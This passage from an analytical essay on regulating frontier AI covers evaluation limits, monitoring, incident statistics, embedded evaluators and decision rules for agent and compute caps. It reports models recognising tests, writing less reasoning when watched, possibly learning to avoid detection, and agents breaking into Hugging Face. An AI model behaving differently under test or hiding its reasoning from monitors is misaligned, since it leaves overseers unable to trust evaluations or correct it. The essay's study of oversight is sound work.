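Two of the three estimates also lie outside the range that the tasks can measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, which has too few long tasks to show where a strong model starts to fail. The horizon then comes from extending the curve beyond most of the data. In an invented example, a model that completes 90% of two-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks would have a horizon of 32 hours under the formula. If the model completed 80% of the eight-hour tasks instead, a difference of one task out of twenty, its horizon would rise to 86 hours.

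The measure worked better on weaker models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. The top of that range is still almost five times the bottom, but the whole range is well within the length of the tasks. A regulator who caps task length therefore needs test tasks considerably longer than the cap, and testers need days to time a person on each one.

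METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other models of its time, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgement relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

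Outsiders can test a model before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. This gives the regulator more time, but the results apply only to the version tested, and further training may change the model.

### Evaluation awareness and readable reasoning

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse, so evaluation awareness can bias both safety and capability tests. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. She doesn't name the testers or describe their method, so the 50% is best treated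 as a rough figure.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in real use. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see half of its true rate of misbehaviour. If it recognises 90%, they will see a tenth. In principle, they could correct for this by dividing the observed rate by the share of tests the model failed to recognise. But this fails if the model mostly recognises the alarming tests, which often look least like ordinary work. Testers may also underestimate how many tests the model recognises, because they can count only those it shows some sign of recognising.

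Much of the monitoring evidence comes from the model's written chain of thought. Monitorability is how well a person or program can tell from this text what the model is doing and why. It declines if the model writes less or if the text no longer reflects what determines the answer. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote much less of its reasoning after being told that a person was reading it, though she gives no figure. This would affect monitoring in everyday use as well as in tests, because companies also read the reasoning of deployed agents.

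METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and saw substantial awareness of the test environment in it, but did not publish a percentage. It praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. Training that punished a model for writing down a bad intention might teach it to leave the intention out while still acting on it.

The misbehaviour that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly open, and METR took some comfort from this. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and the company had shared them, so METR thought it would probably catch more worrying tendencies too. That inference seems rather generous, since catching careless misbehaviour is weak evidence that monitoring would catch careful misbehaviour. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected misbehaviour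 could thus mean that a model has become safer or that it has become harder to monitor. METR thinks a test before release cannot settle which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Tests of safeguards

Safeguard tests measure the protections around a model. Testers try to get past those protections or, as in the invented case, plant mock incidents. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents in a study published in March 2026, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, and later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI.

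A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had. A measured detection rate can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of incidents the testers planted. Suppose the monitoring in the invented case catches 90% of obvious break-ins and 30% of subtle ones. If half of the planted incidents are subtle, its overall rate is 60%. If 80% of the real incidents are subtle, its rate on real incidents is only 42%, and the six it caught imply about 14 in total instead of 10. Planting more mock incidents of the same kinds would not reveal the mistake.

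These results also go out of date quickly. A rate measured on one model's agents may not hold for the next model, even if the monitoring software hasn't changed.

### Incident reports and the meaning of a clean record

An incident is recorded only if somebody notices it, recognises what it is and reports it. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The alleged figure depends on what the state counts as a loss of control. Interpreting it also requires the total number of tasks, because 80 incidents in a hundred thousand tasks would be far more alarming than 80 in a billion.

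A developer may also report no incidents at all. How much this proves depends on the number of tasks. Suppose agents complete n independent tasks, each with the same probability p of an incident. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 tasks produce no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.3%, because at that rate a clean run of 1,000 tasks would still happen about one time in twenty. At a million tasks a week, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 weekly incidents. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tasks.

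The bound assumes independence, which is doubtful for agents. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and a single faulty instruction can mislead a whole group working on the same project. Agents may also influence each other by exchanging messages. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for observations that come in groups:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If 1,000 tasks fall into 20 groups of 50 and the correlation is 0.1, they provide only as much evidence as about 170 independent tasks, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%. If every group always succeeded or failed as a whole, there would be 20 independent observations and the bound would be around 14%. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a record without incidents, so the regulator would have to get it from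 other tests or assume a cautious value.

Under-reporting weakens the bound too. If the monitoring catches only 60% of incidents, 1,000 tasks without a detected incident give an upper bound of 0.3% ÷ 0.6, or 0.5%. Evaluation awareness can weaken it further. If the tasks were tests and the model recognised half of them, only about 500 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to 1%. Both bounds assume that the 60% detection rate is known. If the monitoring never detects a particular kind of incident, a clean record of any length gives no upper bound on how often it occurs.

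### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can examine material that outsiders never receive. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in response. Both commitments are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators.

Evaluators' right to publish was in dispute from the start. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies fear that trade secrets will reach their rivals, but the same information, such as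 how a company trains its models, can be essential for judging the risk.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, which the company announced on 15 October, is the broadest so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the content. Other evaluators work under narrower terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, needs approval to publish.

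OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their terms are narrower. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
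- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

As thezvi points out, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they also can't read the company's internal chat. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction on conversations matters a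 good deal for a regulator, because investigators often learn from an employee's remark which records to request.

Apollo's publication terms are more favourable. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can then explain how the redaction weakens the report. OpenAI may not request a removal merely because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection.

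Most of what outsiders have published from inside the companies comes from earlier or separate arrangements, mostly with METR. In a pilot study, METR examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published its findings nine weeks later, on 19 May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Outside reviewers can evidently reach unwelcome conclusions and publish them. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it.

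Investigators may not have enough time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An investigation of this kind can therefore miss problems too, and nobody has published its error rate.

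METR had 11 weeks and much better data for its November study of Anthropic, but the public can check little of the study. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason is serious if the purpose is to slow the field down, though it also suits the company. It does not apply to a regulator who reads the full evidence in confidence, but the regulator would need the company's consent or a legal power to demand that evidence.

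## Deciding whether to raise, hold or lower a cap

Even a regulator with full access to a company's evidence has to decide on the cap without knowing whether the safeguards are good enough. Waiting for certainty is a decision to keep the old cap in the meantime. Regulators can use decision theory to weigh the mistake of setting the cap too high against the mistake of setting it too low, provided that someone puts figures on both.

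### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability that the safeguards are inadequate for the higher cap, meaning that harm would exceed the level the regulator tolerates. If the safeguards are adequate, raising the cap gains a benefit B. If they are inadequate, raising it causes a net cost H. Holding the cap therefore has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, the benefit it may forgo, and raising it has an expected loss of pH. The regulator should raise the cap only when raising has the smaller expected loss:

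pH < (1 − p)B, so p < B/(B + H)

Let p be the probability that the safeguards are inadequate, H the harm from raising the cap if they are, and B the benefit from raising it if they are adequate. If H is nine times B, the cap should rise only when p is below 10%. The threshold would be 50% if H equalled B, and 1% if H were 99 times B. A regulator who follows this rule will sometimes hold a cap even though the safeguards are probably adequate. For example, when p is 15% and H is 9B, raising the cap would lose 0.5B on average.

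Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the same rule in terms of odds. A developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. A regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100 needs evidence that lowers the odds a hundredfold. Suppose an unsafe model causes harm in 1% of trials and a safe model in 0.5%. Kaur calculates that 915 independent trials without harm would be enough. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the regulator would need about 92,000.

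B and H have to be in the same unit, and few people agree on how to convert them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, and reports lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately. An economist can defend that choice, but a regulator who sets a cap makes the conversion anyway. xAI, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), accepts a system for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. A limit like this implies some ratio of H to B. xAI adds that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark shows. The rule allows for that only if the company fixes its estimate of B before it sees the test result.

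The limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed also leave open how sure someone must be that monitoring is good enough to lift them. They would hold until monitoring reaches "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

### What a passed test changes

In a hypothetical example, a regulator thinks before a test that there is a 30% probability that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Adequate safeguards pass the test 90% of the time and inadequate ones 10%. The harm from raising the cap if the safeguards are inadequate is nine times the benefit if they are adequate, so the regulator can raise it only if the probability that they are inadequate falls below 10%.

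Of 1,000 such developers, 300 would have inadequate safeguards, and 30 of those would pass. Of the 700 with adequate safeguards, 630 would pass. Only 30 of the 660 that pass, or 4.5%, would therefore have inadequate safeguards, so a pass justifies raising the cap. After a failure, the probability that a developer's safeguards are inadequate rises to 79%.

If inadequate safeguards pass the test half of the time, 150 of the 780 developers that pass (19%) have inadequate safeguards, and the cap stays where it is. The cap would also stay there after a failure, so running the test doesn't help the regulator make this decision. From the same starting point, a pass would justify raising the cap only if inadequate safeguards passed no more than about 23% of the time.

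How often inadequate safeguards pass a test thus matters as much as the result, but developers seldom publish this rate. They could estimate it by running the test on a reference model that has the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Evaluation awareness can make the estimate too favourable if the real model recognises the test and the reference model does not.

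Kaur illustrates the same point with red-teaming. If a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign lowers the odds of danger ninefold, as the stronger test above does. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones is nearly useless, since even five independent failures in a row lower the odds less than eightfold. (The hundred prompts an expert tries within one campaign count as one trial, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.) Developers usually report the attackers' success rate, but a high rate does not distinguish between these two cases.

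Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that safeguards are adequate when the harm is rare. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose inadequate safeguards let harm through on 1% of prompts and adequate ones on 0.5%. If a regulator initially saw a 30% chance that the safeguards were inadequate, a clean result on all 520 prompts would lower that to about 3%. If both failure rates were ten times lower, the same result would lower it only to about 25%.

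### Repeated testing

A developer that fails a test will usually try again. If an inadequate system has a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, it has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts. Adequate systems almost always pass at least once.

A regulator who hears only about the successful attempt would put the probability of inadequacy at 4.5%, as before. But if the developer was prepared to make up to five attempts, the right figure is about 15%, and the cap should stay. Even with a maximum of three, the probability would be slightly above 10%.

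The full record would prevent this mistake. If nothing changed between attempts, four failures followed by a pass are 729 times as likely from an inadequate system as from an adequate one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that Bayesian decision theory handles the choice of when to stop testing more naturally than conventional tests do, though someone must still specify the model and the values at stake. In practice the developer will have changed something between attempts, which makes the earlier failures weaker evidence about the current system. But the change may also have taught the system to pass this particular test.

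Engineers who test automated driving have the same problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that extending a test after a disappointing result gives a system that falls short of the requirement another opportunity to pass by chance.

Clinical researchers dealt with this problem decades ago. They want to check a trial's results while it is running so that they can stop giving patients an inferior treatment, but each check is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. In group sequential methods, which the statistician Stuart Pocock described in 1977, researchers plan the checks in advance and apply a stricter standard at each one than a single check would need. This keeps the overall chance of a false success within a limit set before the trial. In the invented example, a regulator who allows five attempts and wants inadequate systems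 to have at most a 10% chance of passing overall must make each attempt hard enough that they pass only about 2% of the time. The harder test will also fail more of the adequate systems, so developers have a reason to ask for fewer attempts.

Having to fix in advance how many times test results will be checked is awkward for AI developers, who test continually. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method without that restriction. After every test session, their algorithm gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The chance that the true probability ever exceeds its bound stays below a level the developer chose beforehand, so the developer can check after each session and stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The guarantee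 assumes that the test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. The bound also doesn't account for severity, so a new failure counts the same whether an agent leaks a password or sabotages a power station.

Successive models create the same problem over a longer period, because each one is another opportunity for a false pass. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a procedure for AI systems that analyse data and are repeatedly updated. It keeps the probability of ever deploying a version with too high an error rate below a preset limit, no matter how the developer chooses the updates. A regulator could similarly allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass for the first model and 1.25% for the second, then keep halving the allowance so that the total never exceeds 5%. But the paper's procedure tests each version on simulated data with known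 answers, and nobody has a comparable simulation of a catastrophe.

### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

The regulator usually chooses between raising the cap now and deciding later with more information, not between raising it and holding it for good, as assumed so far. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) analyse choices of this kind. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the farmland would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic material. The owner can wait and still clear the forest later, but cannot bring it back once it is cleared. Economists call the expected gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known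 its quasi-option value.

An invented example shows how much this can change the decision. Suppose p is 8% and H is nine times B, so the expected-loss rule favours raising the cap now. The benefit accrues evenly over ten quarters, so waiting one quarter forgoes a tenth of B. At the end of that quarter, the regulator will learn for certain whether the safeguards are adequate. The table compares the expected gain when raising the cap causes the full harm with the expected gain when the harm also accrues over ten quarters and stops once the regulator lowers the cap again.

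| | Raise now | Wait one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is irreversible | 0.20B | 0.83B |
| Harm stops when the cap comes down | 0.85B | 0.83B |

If the harm is irreversible, waiting is worth about four times as much as raising the cap now, and raising it now makes sense only if p is below about 1.1% instead of 10%. If the regulator can stop the harm after a quarter, raising the cap now is slightly better. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a training cap or a release of downloadable weights than for a limit on the number of agents. A limit on agents is easier to tighten again, although some of what agents do is also irreversible.

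The example is biased toward waiting because it assumes that a quarter will be enough to settle the question. The OECD stresses that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades. Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption holds only partly for AI because some evidence appears only after the cap has changed.

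Waiting also carries risks. The OECD notes that in climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the climate that existed before the warming. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may come soon. A regulator considering whether to lower a cap is often in the second position, because evidence about rare harms accumulates slowly and AI systems change fast.

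Holding a cap on capability does not remove the danger from models that already exist. Gan works out the value of one month's pause in development as

v = mA − w

Here A is the total risk of catastrophe still to come on the path to the most advanced models, m is roughly the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces that risk, and w is the risk of running the current model for another month. Gan measures risk as a hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. At the start of an 18-month period of rapid development, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, the first month of a pause has a value of 0.117 and lowers that probability to about 72%. The value of pausing for another month turns negative after month 15.9, because by then the existing model is dangerous and there is little development left that new safety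 research could make safer. If safety research makes no progress during a pause, m is zero and the pause only adds risk. These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the dates are less reliable than the formula.

Customers also lose from a pause. Gan infers a level of research productivity from the same judgements. At that level, of the plans of this type that keep monthly risk under a fixed ceiling, the one that gives up the least value starts with 7.5 months of safety research and loses 4.1% of the value of five years' services.

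Raising the cap in small steps is a compromise between acting now and waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, the best path of adoption is gradual and typically speeds up. They also find that if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

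### Separate levels for raising and lowering

Using the same threshold to raise and lower the cap would make it move back and forth needlessly. Suppose the true probability of inadequacy stays at 10%, exactly where B and H balance, and the regulator's quarterly estimates scatter around it by chance. Half of the estimates will fall below 10% and half above, so the cap will change every second quarter on average with no change in the underlying risk.

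Changing a cap is also expensive. Developers have to hire or release staff, renegotiate contracts and reconfigure their monitoring, and inspectors have to check the result. If each change costs C, the regulator should raise the cap only when the expected gain exceeds C, and lower it only when the expected harm avoided exceeds the lost benefit by at least C:

raise if p < (B − C)/(B + H)

lower if p > (B + C)/(B + H)

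If H is nine times B and C is half of B, the regulator raises the cap when p is below 5%, lowers it when p is above 15%, and holds it in between. If the quarterly estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, chance alone now changes the cap about once in five years. *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) finds a similar range for companies, which do best to neither invest nor sell when the value of an extra unit of capital lies between two thresholds.

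The gap between the probabilities at which a regulator raises and lowers the cap makes the cap slower to respond to real changes. If the probability of inadequacy rises from 6% to 14%, a cap that was raised earlier will stay up, even though a regulator setting it for the first time would choose the lower cap. So the gap should be no wider than the burden of changing the cap and the noise in the estimates require.

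The two levels also need not be equally far from 10%. The value of waiting is a reason to move the raising level down, since the harm from a premature increase may be irreversible. It is a much weaker reason to delay a reduction, because the regulator can usually restore a cap it lowered by mistake, even if some business has gone elsewhere by then.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

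These calculations start from a probability that reasonable people may dispute. In the invented example, a developer who starts at 10% instead of 30% would raise the cap even after the weak test, which lowers the estimate to 6%. A critic who starts at 60% would hold the cap even after the strong test, which lowers the estimate to 14%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. More test results would eventually bring their estimates closer, but the decision may be due before then.

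Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, starts from this disagreement. Analysts run each candidate policy through many models of the world, without trying to agree on one set of probabilities, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then adjust the policy and test it again until it performs tolerably in most of the models. Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes applied the approach to climate policy in their 1996 paper *When we don't know the costs or the benefits*, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites.

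A small version with invented numbers returns to the developer that runs 10,000 agents. The figures are net benefits in arbitrary units.

| Cap | Incidents rise in proportion to agents | Incidents rise much faster than agents | Refused customers go to an uncapped rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 15,000 agents | 5 | −5 | −1 |
| 20,000 agents | 10 | −20 | 1 |

Someone who puts 80% on proportional incidents and 10% on each alternative would choose 20,000 agents. Someone who puts 70% on rapidly rising incidents, 20% on proportional ones and 10% on the rival would stay at 10,000. A cap of 15,000 is not the best choice under any of the three models, but it falls at most 5 units short of the best, while 10,000 could fall 10 short and 20,000 could fall 20 short. Both sides might accept 15,000 while still disagreeing about how likely each model is. An actual analysis would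 use hundreds or thousands of cases and also consider policies that change course, such as a cap of 15,000 agents that automatically returns to 10,000 after a given number of incidents.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly recommends that public bodies adopt rules that stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier argues for this approach but does not test it, and robust decision making has no track record with AI caps either.

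### Worst-case reasoning and its limits

A regulator who looks only at the worst outcome of each option in the table above would choose a cap of 10,000 agents, where the worst result is −4. But this method can justify almost any cap, depending on which models someone puts in the table. If a critic adds a model in which even 10,000 agents cause a catastrophe, the regulator would choose a cap of zero. Adding a model in which any cap gives an authoritarian state a permanent lead would instead justify having no cap.

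The expected-loss rule has the same weakness if H can be set arbitrarily high. If H is a million times B, the cap can rise only when p is below one in a million, which no feasible test will show. Kaur calculates that once the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials without harm would not halve the odds of danger.

Defenders of worst-case methods can reply that the list should contain only models that the evidence does not rule out. Gan's calculation shows how much the result depends on which models remain. In it, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. To keep the most advanced model under the ceiling, safety research has to cut that model's risk by a factor of 57, which would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan infers. Development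 may last 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the permitted 12. So no policy can keep both promises unless research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan infers. A regulator who cannot exclude the possibility that safety research achieves nothing has to give up one of the promises, and worst-case methods cannot identify a policy that keeps both until there is evidence about productivity.

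Comparing how far each option falls short of the best one, as in the example with the agents, helps somewhat because it counts the benefits that a strict cap gives up. But a model that predicts a severe enough catastrophe will still outweigh all the others. Anyone who proposes such a model, or one in which a cap lets a rival win, should therefore say roughly how probable it is and what evidence would count against it.

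Another way to limit worst-case reasoning is to apply it only to what the regulator cannot investigate. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume a regulator who uses ordinary probabilities for the technology's dangers but assumes the worst about what the company privately knows and wants. They prove that the best policy is then for the regulator to cap how far the company can scale up in each period, and to revise the cap as the regulator learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which applies a similar approach to research quotas, concedes in a footnote some tension in using expected values for one kind of uncertainty and the worst case for another. The division still seems sensible for AI, since tests and incident records provide some evidence about danger but almost none about a company's private intentions.

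Both sides of the debate over regulation also make worst-case arguments. Some people want to delay AI development until risk management can give high assurance, and others want to delay regulation until the science is mature. Karnofsky finds both positions unattractive because either delay could last decades. He wants companies to adopt imperfect rules early and revise them often, and would judge companies partly by how often they make revisions.

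## Revising a cap by schedule or formula

A regulator can write its revision rule in advance, as a schedule of dates or a formula that calculates a new limit from a measurement. Heim and Koessler describe two ways to update a compute threshold. The regulator can set a fixed value and change it by decision, as the European Union and the United States chose to do, or it can let the threshold move automatically, for example by keeping it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override an automatic threshold, because researchers may learn something about dangerous models that the formula does not cover.

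A cap set at a fixed value needs frequent review. Executive Order 14110 called for updates on a "regular basis", and Heim and Koessler thought this should mean checking at least every couple of months whether a change was needed. An automatic rule saves that work only if it accounts for the main reasons for change, some of which favor raising the cap and others lowering it.

### Reasons to lower a threshold and reasons to raise it

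To keep tracking the same level of capability, a threshold has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler treat this as the fastest it would need to fall to keep risk constant, because better defences may make the same capability less dangerous. In that case, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is, or rise.

A regulator that wants to oversee only the few most advanced models has to raise the threshold as the field grows. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the 10²⁶ threshold as one that would rise over time and affect only a small number of frontier systems. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act similarly, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

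Efficiency gains can be a reason to raise a reporting threshold, because they let start-ups and universities train models that trigger the paperwork. This argument is much weaker for a cap, since a dangerous model should not be permitted just because more companies can afford to build it.

### How fast a fixed cap drifts

The drift of a fixed cap can be calculated in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a model trained with C operations t years after the base date has an effective compute of

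E = C × g^t

To keep E constant, a cap that starts at C₀ has to fall to

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the cap starts at 10²⁶ operations and efficiency triples every year, the cap must fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year. The table applies the formula to three published growth rates.

| Efficiency growth per year | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | Time for the cap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 months |
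| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3 months |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of about 5 after one year, 28 after two and 150 after three. A regulator who assumes a rate of 3 when the true rate is 16 would let effective compute at the cap grow more than fivefold a year while believing it was constant. A regulator who made the opposite mistake would make the cap about five times stricter every year. Regulators who use a formula with a fixed rate should therefore not go long without estimating the rate again.

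Better defences would slow the required fall in the cap. If they hypothetically doubled the tolerable effective compute each year while efficiency tripled, the cap would have to fall by only a third, to 6.7 × 10²⁵. But nobody has measured how quickly defences raise the tolerable level, which the formula would need.

The effect of a fixed cap on inference also changes over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, fell by an estimated factor of 3.2 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The 90% interval was 1.5 to 6.8.

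### What the efficiency estimates measure

The rate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports, they found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. That range alone would put the example's cap between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵ after a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

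*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. With training compute held fixed, models gained about 0.297 units on this scale per year. Multiplying compute by e, about 2.7, added 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Among the models with the most efficient methods, the central estimate was 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

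The rate of 16 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so a high rate suits its case for low caps. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach that score. This compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of about 60. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

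Results for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that reasoning models replace some training compute with inference. When the author removed two models that the commenter suspected of distorting the result, the average fell to 44 times a year but the median stayed at 16. The commenter still agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress, and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year.

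The dispute is about catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers find ways to reach an already demonstrated capability with less compute. Catch-up can be fast because developers can train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best models when compute stays the same. A regulator who wants to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach should use the catch-up rate, while one who wants to know how far developers could surpass existing models under a fixed cap needs the frontier rate. The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used for them.

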